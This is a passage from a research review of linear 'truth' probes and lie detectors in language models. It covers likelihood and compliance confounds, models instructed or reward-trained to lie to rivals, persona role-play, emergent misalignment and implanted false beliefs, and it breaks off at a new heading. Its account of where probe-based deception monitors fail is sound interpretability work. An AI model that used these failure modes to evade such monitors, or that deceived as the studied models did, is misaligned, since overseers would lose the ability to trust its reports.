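Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect likelihood. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 pieces of text, each up to 100 tokens long, and ended each piece with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. One piece is a blurb for a market report on sweaters that breaks off mid-sentence, so it makes no claim that could be true or false. Probes trained on this text did well on the translations, where likelihood and truth coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two diverge.

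The strongest evidence against the idea that probes follow likelihood comes from a probe trained on city statements and their negations. Probability was of little use for telling true statements from false ones in this training data, because it correlated positively with truth in one half and negatively in the other. The probe was almost always right on negated translations, where probability is almost perfectly negatively correlated with truth.

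Other transfer results rule out likelihood less clearly. Probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on the plain translations, whereas *How High Is 0.6?* reports 0.49 for a classifier that uses only the words. Wording therefore can't explain the transfer, but likelihood still could, because it correlates with truth in the translations and a probe for likely text also does well on them.

The same problem affects a steering experiment on the plain translations. Marks and Tegmark added a direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled them true as confidently as it does true statements. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction computed from likely text scored 0.70, not far below the 0.85 for the direction computed from cities and their negations. The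 gap was wider when they steered the model towards labelling true statements false, with scores of 0.54 for likely text and 0.97 for cities and their negations. Steering on negated translations would have separated the two directions better.

Training a probe on negated statements can't keep it from following a feature that also takes "not" into account, such as whether a statement is commonly believed. "Beijing is not in Japan" is both true and commonly believed, so a probe that follows common belief would pass every test that uses such negations.

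### Truth against likelihood, a persona's belief and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which the true answer always lacks a feature that usually goes with truth. Bürger, who led the work on the two-dimensional truth subspace, is one of them.

| Feature | How the false answer comes to have it | Answers |
|---|---|---|
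| Likelihood | The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that rewards wrong answers, most of them answered wrongly, and then gets a new question | 200 |
| Persona belief | The prompt says that the model is playing Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way | 200 |
| Compliance | The prompt demands square brackets, and the candidate answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]" | 400 |

Half the answers in each dataset are true. In the likelihood dataset, the model gave the false answer a higher probability every time.

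Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play 15 personas who get basic facts wrong, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered each of 1,486 questions once in the persona and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. Six of the nine existing probes the researchers tried scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B's answers. But a probe could score that well just by detecting the persona prompt, since every false answer followed one and no true answer did. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt and tested the probes again.

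Eight of the nine probes come from earlier work, and the ninth is a chat version of one of them. All nine are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table lists their AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
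| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Role-played stories with a motive to lie | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
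| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The probes in the top two rows were trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and translations, with negations. They pass the likelihood test, as expected from Marks and Tegmark's control, but rank "[11]" above "(13)" almost every time, even though their training data contained no formatting rules. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat training causes this, because it makes dishonesty another way of breaking the rules. This may also partly explain why probes for plain facts did so badly on expectation-inverted lying, where a true statement breaks the instruction.

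A simpler explanation is that the probe may respond to errors of any kind, and an answer in the wrong brackets is an error in one sense. Either way, the activations contained information about the sum, since the new probe could extract it.

The results look less orderly when the other two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, are included. The chat version of the fact-trained probe scored 0.79 on persona belief in Llama, 0.00 in Gemma 3 and 1.00 in Gemma 4. The examples in each dataset are near copies of one another, so a small shift in the probe's direction can probably reverse its results on all of them at once. A score of 0 or 1 is therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. Even so, the same training data clearly produced probes with different weaknesses in different models.

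The new probe trains on the same statements plus questions about chemical symbols. In a third of its training data, the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe trains on both answers, with "Yes" labelled true, even though the model gives "No" more than 99% of their combined probability. Adding these questions raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00.

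Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is partly built in. The persona test is more convincing because its topics are new and its answers are full sentences, though the true answer is still the unlikely one that goes against the instructions, as in training. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, and its score fell to 0.69 in Gemma 3 with a wizard from *Harry Potter*. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but 0.17 on answers after the same persona prompt, so some other confound must be affecting it.

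### When the instruction decides the answer

If a prompt tells a model to lie, the correct label is the opposite of the one it is supposed to output. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to label statements True or False, with an instruction to be truthful, a neutral instruction, or an instruction to label the statements incorrectly. When told to label incorrectly, Llama gave the correct label to 10% of simple affirmative statements, down from 97%.

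Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict the label the prompt called for, using the activation just before the reply. The probes worked under all three instructions, and worked best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the model still represents the facts and that later layers only select the opposite word.

Good probe accuracy under each instruction can't show whether a model's truth representation stays the same or flips when the prompt calls for lies. Under that instruction, the label to predict is the truth with its sign changed, and a linear probe can predict it by reversing its weights. Training a probe under one instruction and testing it under another would distinguish the two possibilities.

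They also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, the average features under the deceptive instruction moved well away from those under the truthful one, while truthful and neutral stayed close (cosine above 0.95). A few features were active under one instruction and inactive under the other. But these averages pool true and false statements, so the shift could be how the model represents having been told to deceive. This makes the result good evidence that the instruction changes the activations, but weak evidence that the truth direction flips.

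*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can seem to reveal a flip in a model's representation of truth when the model still encodes the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The secret and the prescribed answer are always the same in these conversations, so probes for either would get identical labels and end up with identical weights. The training data therefore doesn't determine which of the two the probe detects.

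With rivals, the labels are opposites. If the probe ranks a secret of 1 above a secret of 0 in only 1% of pairs, it ranks a prescribed 1 above a prescribed 0 in the other 99%. Hence, on conversations with rivals,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

A truth probe that scores close to 0 on a lying model is an excellent detector of the answer the model is supposed to give. The low score doesn't mean that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

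Jayabahu's remedy is to train probes on allies and rivals together, always with the secret as the label. Each prompt also assigns random letters to 0 and 1, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to output. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that learned through rewards to lie to every rival, probes trained only on allies scored 0.006 on average at the last layer, while probes trained on both scored 1.000 on the same activations.

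Jayabahu points out that this resembles the problem with negation. Training only on allies mixes truth with the prescribed answer, just as training only on affirmative statements mixes $t_G$ with $t_P$. Depth matters here too, since the ally-only probes often ranked the secrets correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones.

The ally-only probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, it scored 0.82 and 0.97 for truth. Small changes in training can also affect what a probe follows. For one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that wording scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained on another wording scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on allies, so testing on allies would not have revealed the difference.

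The probe trained on both had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu also had the model infer the value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model that had to infer the value lied reliably. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which people monitoring a new model may not have.

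A probe of this kind might equally follow the answer the model actually gives. Jayabahu's most reliable liars almost always gave the prescribed answer, so their results can't show which of the two the probe follows. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to the first turn of a conversation and then left it unchanged. The probe's output moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user's next message, which makes it plausible that probes of this kind follow the model's own answer.

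### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made true and false statements equally unlikely instead of setting likelihood against truth. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged words to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, negated sentences, and translated them into French and Spanish by machine. They measured how unlikely the result was by its perplexity,

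$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

New probes were trained on each altered dataset, so a low score can't be due to a lack of typos in the probe's training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and the score fell as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in ten models from four families, though its steepness varied a lot. The decline was similar for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

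Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to the training text. This differs from the claim that probes detect likelihood, because the typos affect true and false statements alike. The result also doesn't show that the truth direction is at fault, since a typo in a city's name may keep the model from recognising the city, leaving no truth value to represent. Llama-3.1-8B's direct answers about whether the simple statements were true became less reliable even faster than the probes did, as one would expect if the model could no longer identify the fact.

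Translation also lowered the scores without raising perplexity, so rarity can't fully explain the drop. Some of the machine translations may have been wrong. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the score of a retrained neural-network probe, which supports the view that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes' training data. Haller and colleagues left out ordinary paraphrases because they are hard to generate reliably, so the experiment doesn't show how probes perform on facts reworded in ordinary language.

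### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A statement about an invented city is unlikely text, but the model has no information showing that it is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used such statements to train a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. It combines three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. Training uses the few tokens with the clearest signal, rather than only the last token. These tokens come from the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A calibration step allows the probe to assign several labels, or none, when the classification is uncertain.

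Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the three-way probe with two-way probes, including the difference in means and TTPD, in models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The three-way probe transferred best between statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The two-way probes misclassified invented cases, even with an option to leave a case unclassified. The researchers also steered the models and measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than that of a random one. On their scale, the effect was 0.44 for the three-way probe's "true" direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the difference in means.

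The claim that truth and falsehood are not symmetrical rests partly on the cosine similarity of the "true" and "false" directions, which was not −1. That may be a consequence of adding a third class, the invented statements labelled "neither". If the average activations for the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the direction from the other two classes to "true" and the direction from the other two to "false" would have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though truth and falsehood are symmetrical in that arrangement. The cosine similarity would be −1 if the average for "neither" lay midway between the averages for "true" and "false". The result is therefore better evidence that "neither" has a signal of its own than that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical.

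That signal may reflect strange words instead of missing knowledge, because names like "Staakess" and "candigemia" don't look like anything in the training text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say researchers should check this with more natural examples, such as facts from after the model's training.

### Which confounds the tests exclude

Likelihood is the easiest of these confounds to rule out. In chat format, the probe trained on affirmative and negated statements scored at least 0.84 on von Klinski and colleagues' likelihood test in all three models, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.00 in all three. These results don't rule out likelihood for probes trained only on affirmative statements, and the plain-text version of the first probe scored only 0.59 in Gemma 4.

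The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 1.00 in all three models when tested on the belief of a played persona. Only the new probe passed the compliance test in all three models, which none of the nine existing probes did. It scored at least 0.99 after training on examples in which answering truthfully meant disobeying the instructions.

Fewer tests have examined plausibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed, and warns that the probes may follow coherence or likelihood. A separate probe for whether the era believed a falsehood was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This is only weak evidence that the truth probe doesn't track what the era believed, because a low cosine between two probes proves little. None of these tests distinguishes a probe for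 truth from a probe for what educated people today commonly believe.

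## Whether the direction holds when context, role or training changes

Researchers can also keep a sentence the same and change its context. If the direction marks truth in the world, "Paris is in France" should score the same in a geography lesson and in an argument. But the score for "The children are wet" should depend on the earlier text, because the sentence has no truth value until it is clear which children it is about. Cases are harder when the context contradicts something the model learned in training.

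### Premises placed before a statement

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on statements that follow a related premise. Some premises describe a picture the model can't see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" is followed by the statement "The children are wet". Other premises are true sentences relevant to a school science question, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and the statement that follows gives a right or wrong answer to the question. The prompt labels each premise as correct or incorrect.

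The table shows the average probability that these statements are true, as estimated by logistic regression probes in Llama-2-7B. A supported statement follows from the premise, and a contradicted one conflicts with it.

| Material | Premises in the probe's training | Supported, premise "correct" | Supported, premise "incorrect" | Contradicted, premise "correct" | Contradicted, premise "incorrect" |
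|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Science | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pictures | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Pictures | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

On the science questions, calling a true premise incorrect moved the probes' scores for both right and wrong answers towards 0.5. The prompt didn't change which answers were right, so the scores partly reflected the prompt rather than the facts. That may be reasonable if the model was unsure of the answer.

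The probes made a clearer error on the picture descriptions. If it is incorrect to describe a picture as children playing in water, there is little reason to think that the children are wet. Yet when a premise was called incorrect, the probe trained with premises barely lowered the probability of statements the premise supported, and the probe trained without premises raised it. The probe trained with premises had seen only premises called correct, so it could have learned to detect whether a statement matches its premise.

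Schouten and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant text moves a probe. If $p(h)$ is the probability of a statement alone and $p(h;q)$ its probability after the real premise, the error for an irrelevant text $r$ is

$$\frac{|\,p(h;r) - p(h)\,|}{|\,p(h;q) - p(h)\,|}$$

A value of 1 means that the irrelevant text moved the probe's output as far as the real premise did. For the science probe trained without premises, the average was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training with premises lowered these to 0.52 and 0.58. The measure is rather strict because it counts movement in either direction, so random jitter adds to the error even if it averages to zero.

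Two more scores cover premises that the prompt calls incorrect. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.5 alone, 0.8 after a supporting premise, and 0.6 when the prompt calls that premise incorrect. The first score assumes that the model should accept the prompt's label, which would put the probability at 0.5 or lower, so the error is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The second assumes that the model should use its own assessment of the premise, which would keep the probability at 0.8, so the error is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. No model can score zero on both. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning shifted the balance towards accepting the prompt's label.

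Schouten and colleagues tested whether a premise's position on the direction matters by moving the premise's activations towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. The probability of statements the premise supported fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of statements it contradicted rose. If the added vector had simply carried over into later tokens, it wouldn't have had opposite effects on the two kinds of statement, so the model seems to use the premise's position, or something close to it, when it processes what follows.

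Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with longer contexts, such as fact-checks and film synopses. They prompted each model to support a statement and then to refute it, and subtracted the false response's activation from the true response's. They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without context.

The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle ones, around layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. In that model's last layer, context that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless text did. Context that agreed with what the model had learned turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than such text. Context also usually lengthened the vector in this model, raising its squared length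 by an average of 1% to 34%, depending on the dataset.

These angles are weaker evidence about truth than they appear to be, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both vectors but leave their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. The measurements therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of which is right.

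### Later text and questions about correctness

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned simple true and false statements into short conversations with Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Probes trained on the bare statements worked well when a conversation ended with the statement. Both these probes and probes trained on the short conversations worked poorly when unrelated small talk followed the statement.

This failure seems to depend more on which token the probe reads than on where the statement falls along the direction. Information flows only forward, so later small talk can't change the activation at the end of a lie, and a probe that read that token would give the same score as in the short conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens read the last token of the whole conversation, which may not carry the truth value of an earlier sentence. Reading at the lie instead would require knowing where it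 is, and that is usually unknown during monitoring.

To improve transfer to longer conversations, the researchers ended every conversation, in training and testing, with the same phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Transfer improved greatly, though performance fell slightly on some of the short conversations. A phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain comes from making all the endings alike. The researchers also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which is impossible for a single new conversation.

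Probes sometimes still transfer when context is added. Bao and colleagues report that their statement probes worked with both solved examples in the prompt and material from external sources.

Asking a model whether a statement is correct also changes the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements framed by "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were almost perpendicular for simple city statements. Probes trained with differently worded questions found closely aligned directions.

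A low cosine is weak evidence of a difference, but the probes also transferred less well. When Poulis and colleagues tested the bare-statement probes with the question added, performance dropped sharply in certain layers on plain and negated city statements. It also dropped a lot on statements that count cities, but less on arithmetic. Results were similar when the prompt ended with a full stop instead of a colon, so the last token's identity isn't the cause.

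Adding the question did not change whether the statements were true, so a marker of truth alone should not have moved. The most likely cause of the shift is the model's upcoming "yes" or "no" answer, which may also explain why the question improves transfer from sums to city statements.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a direction through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". They then added up how much higher the probe scored the factual answer $a^{+}$ than the other answer $a^{-}$:

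$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher overall.

The margin turned negative after a prompt announced an "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may just have tracked the answer the model was prompted to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples with factually correct labels.

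A test of the new probe used a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about chakras. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only to 95% on the general ones.

A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, but this test is less clear because the labels assume the model has no experiences.

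Other tests make it unlikely that the conversation changed what the model believes. Gemma had not written these conversations, and the results were similar when it wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. One extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the chakra margin partway back. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth as the speakers alternated. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations fit the role the model is playing at that moment. The argument between the two copies is the best evidence for this, since a settled belief would be unlikely to reverse with each speaker.

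A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, which suggests that text presented as fiction has less effect than the model's own side of a conversation. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so they may not disappear as models grow. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions.

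Conversations can also reverse the effect of an intervention. Lampinen and colleagues found a separate direction, read just before the answer, that pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty context. The same intervention made the model favour "no" on the chakra questions after the chakra conversation, but still pushed it towards "yes" after the consciousness conversation.

A single user message can weaken a probe. In *Not One Belief*, the probe fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers had an AUROC of 0.848 on those answers, but only 0.649 after the user argued for a wrong answer. When the model was asked about its own answer, the probability it gave to "true" did not deteriorate (0.852 before and 0.862 after).

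This probe's score rose even when the model repeated a wrong answer, because the probe tends to follow the answer that the model keeps. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise, but the result did not replicate in four other models, so it may be specific to some models or to how the probe fits them.

### Roles that leave the probe almost unmoved

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested whether probes follow the role a model plays. If they do, asking the model to be Charles Darwin should raise their scores for Victorian errors. The test used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of an era. For each one, the researchers wrote 120 falsehoods that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and another 120 on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

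Probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table compares three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. In the challenge, the model has just asserted a falsehood and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Rise in probe score | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
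| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model to follow a written description of a character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. The probe figure for emergent misalignment covers falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities, so the last row uses different statements from the others.

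After training on answers in character, the model identified itself as the persona 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for the persona's errors hardly changed, and the model usually gave up those errors when challenged. With prompting alone, the probe also scored these errors well below true statements. In ordinary role-play, then, the direction mostly tracks what the model treats as true outside the role.

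Prompting and training on in-character answers still had a small selective effect. For all 15 personas, they lowered scores less for falsehoods the persona believed than for matched falsehoods. The believed falsehoods' scores rose by only 0.05 to 0.43, so they must have been about 0.38 before the training. The probe therefore already scored these falsehoods well above ordinary ones, perhaps because they are more plausible or appear more often in old books.

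The two deeper kinds of training raised both the probe scores and how often the models defended falsehoods, but not in proportion. Open Character Training produced slightly more defended falsehoods than emergent misalignment, with less than half the rise in probe score. The misaligned model also defended falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so defending a claim is an imperfect sign that a model represents it as true. The persona models were more likely to defend individual statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was only 0.21.

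A persona prompt has little effect on this probe, while a conversation about chakras reverses the one used by Lampinen and colleagues, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at a "Yes" or "No" that the model had supposedly just given, and that activation may reflect how well the answer fits the conversation. The role-play probe read a complete statement, usually in the user's turn, though moving the statements to the model's turn made little difference. The prompts also differ, since a persona prompt describing Darwin contains no argument that the aether exists. Running both probes on the same conversations would show which of these differences matters.

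### Facts that a model learns but that are false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true, one claim at a time. Some were plausible, such as a recent political event that never happened, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that present the claim as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

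When prompting or document training was used to replace a fact with a false claim, a logistic regression probe trained on general knowledge mostly classified the claim as true and the fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. The facts had not changed, so in these cases the direction marks something that depends on what the model has read.

The probe doesn't necessarily detect a stable belief. Models that had only read a claim in a prompt often abandoned it when a second model argued against it, whereas document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was absurd. The probe gave similar readings in both cases. A high score may therefore mean that a statement is true according to the current prompt, even if the model would abandon it when challenged.

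This also helps explain the role-play results. Slocum and colleagues wrote prompts to convince the model of a claim and used the most effective of 20 for each claim, whereas a persona prompt only specifies who is speaking. A model that tracks which information to rely on would plausibly treat the two kinds of prompt differently, as it would a story and a news report.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and added 20 subjects with no implanted claims. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60, labelling implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the one left out. Unlike the standard probe, this one classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, so the activations contained a difference that the standard direction had missed.

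That difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims. Some of the simpler features that make up the probe's direction responded to hypothetical scenarios, and others to how normal a text seems. The invented documents also use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected traces of the documents. Including implanted truths in the training data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

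After document training, the strict probe did not flag any of the false events dated after the model's original training data ended, and it missed three of the five dated before. The model had no information contradicting the later events, so accepting them was reasonable given the documents. A probe can at best detect a conflict between a statement and what the model has learned, so it cannot detect a falsehood that the model has learned as true.

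## Where the direction comes from and whether models use it

A probe can classify statements perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose two numbers in an activation are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers use only the second. A probe that uses the first will classify every statement correctly, but changing that number won't affect the output. Conversely, a direction that separates true from false statements badly may still affect the output a lot, because later layers are sensitive to it.

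This is why Harding requires evidence both that a model contains the information and that it uses the representation. Knowing how the direction arises in training would help show whether a model uses it, since a model that learned the direction because it improves text prediction probably does. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give one account of how the direction arises.

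### Why predicting text could reward a truth signal

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat. A model that encodes the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

Their evidence from real text is weak. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 2.1% of events as certainly false. The probability that two events from the same article were both labelled false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if these labels were scattered at random. But labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through counts as a false event. The figures therefore show that denied events cluster,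 not that false statements do.

To study the idea in isolation, they trained small transformers on artificial sequences of four tokens. Each sequence has a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Nothing in the wording distinguishes true sequences from false ones.

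Consider a model that has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, it can do no better than give the memorised attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. If it checks the first pair, it can tell whether the memorised attribute is likely to come next. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

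$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, the model saves 6.6 bits on each false sequence and 0.014 bits on each true one, an average of 0.08 bits per sequence. The average saving peaks at 1 bit when half the sequences are false. Separating true from false therefore lowers the model's loss even when falsehoods are rare, but only slightly.

### How a single layer can compute it

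In the simplest version of the model, attention just averages what the earlier tokens contribute. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$, and let $e$ and $u$ stand for the vectors that represent tokens as inputs and as predictions. During training, the subject comes to contribute $u_{g(x)} - e_x$, which adds the expected attribute and subtracts the subject itself. The attribute $y$ contributes $e_{g^{-1}(y)} - u_y$, which adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. If all these terms are equally strong, the sum is

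$$\left(u_{g(x)} - u_y\right) + \left(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x\right)$$

When the attribute is correct, everything cancels. When it is wrong, four separate terms remain, and the activation is longer.

The model then rescales every activation to a fixed length, a step called normalisation, and this makes the difference linear. With all strengths set to 1, the activation at the first attribute has a squared length of 2 after a correct pair and 3 after an incorrect one. Part of this activation marks the token's position, and that part has size 1 in every sequence. Rescaling changes its size to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, after a correct pair and $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, after an incorrect one, so a linear probe can tell the two apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate them at this token without the rescaling.

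The same thing happens at the second subject, where the model predicts the final attribute. Rescaling increases the score of the memorised answer after a correct pair, but after an incorrect pair that answer only has the same score as the correct attribute of the first subject, so the model is less confident.

Even in this tiny model, a probe can read information that the model doesn't use for its prediction. A probe that reads the position marker classifies every sequence correctly, but the model's output step ignores the marker, and the model adjusts its confidence using the length of the activation. Changing the marker after the rescaling would therefore not change the prediction.

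### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with $\rho = 0.99$. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model had memorised the attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after an incorrect pair. Only after about 7,500 batches did a linear probe abruptly become able to separate true from false. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after incorrect pairs.

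Making falsehoods rarer delayed the separation, as the loss formula suggests. The separation still appeared when one sequence in a thousand was false, but not when all were true. Transformers with two to nine layers went through the same two phases when trained on short English sentences, paired so that both were true or both were false.

Large models trained on ordinary text show some sign of the same behaviour. When Llama-3-8B had to complete a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times more probable after two true sentences than after two false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training, using a probe that predicts whether the surrounding sentences are true.

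| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. The incentive to separate true from false may therefore carry over to real models, but the normalisation mechanism apparently doesn't.

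### What such a direction would represent

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. A direction learned this way marks whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised. The direction would therefore mark a misconception as true if the training text repeated it often enough. This fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that, after a model was trained on invented documents, a standard probe classified most of the false claims as true.

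The account also does not explain how models handle negation. "Beijing is not in China" contains the same matching pair as "Beijing is in China", so comparing expected and actual attributes should give the same result for both. The account therefore explains the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, more directly than the general one, $t_G$. Handling "not" would require a further step.

A bigger gap is that each model learned only one relation, such as where people work. A model that learns several has to connect France with Paris as its capital and with the euro as its currency, and each relation could produce a mismatch signal along its own direction. Training might favour a shared direction, because if a false claim about capitals makes a false claim about currencies more likely, a signal that serves both would improve predictions. But training may not find that solution, and Ravfogel and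 colleagues leave generalisation between relations to later work. The account is even harder to apply to sums, because a model has to compute most of them and can't compare them with a memorised answer.

### Making a model treat a false statement as true

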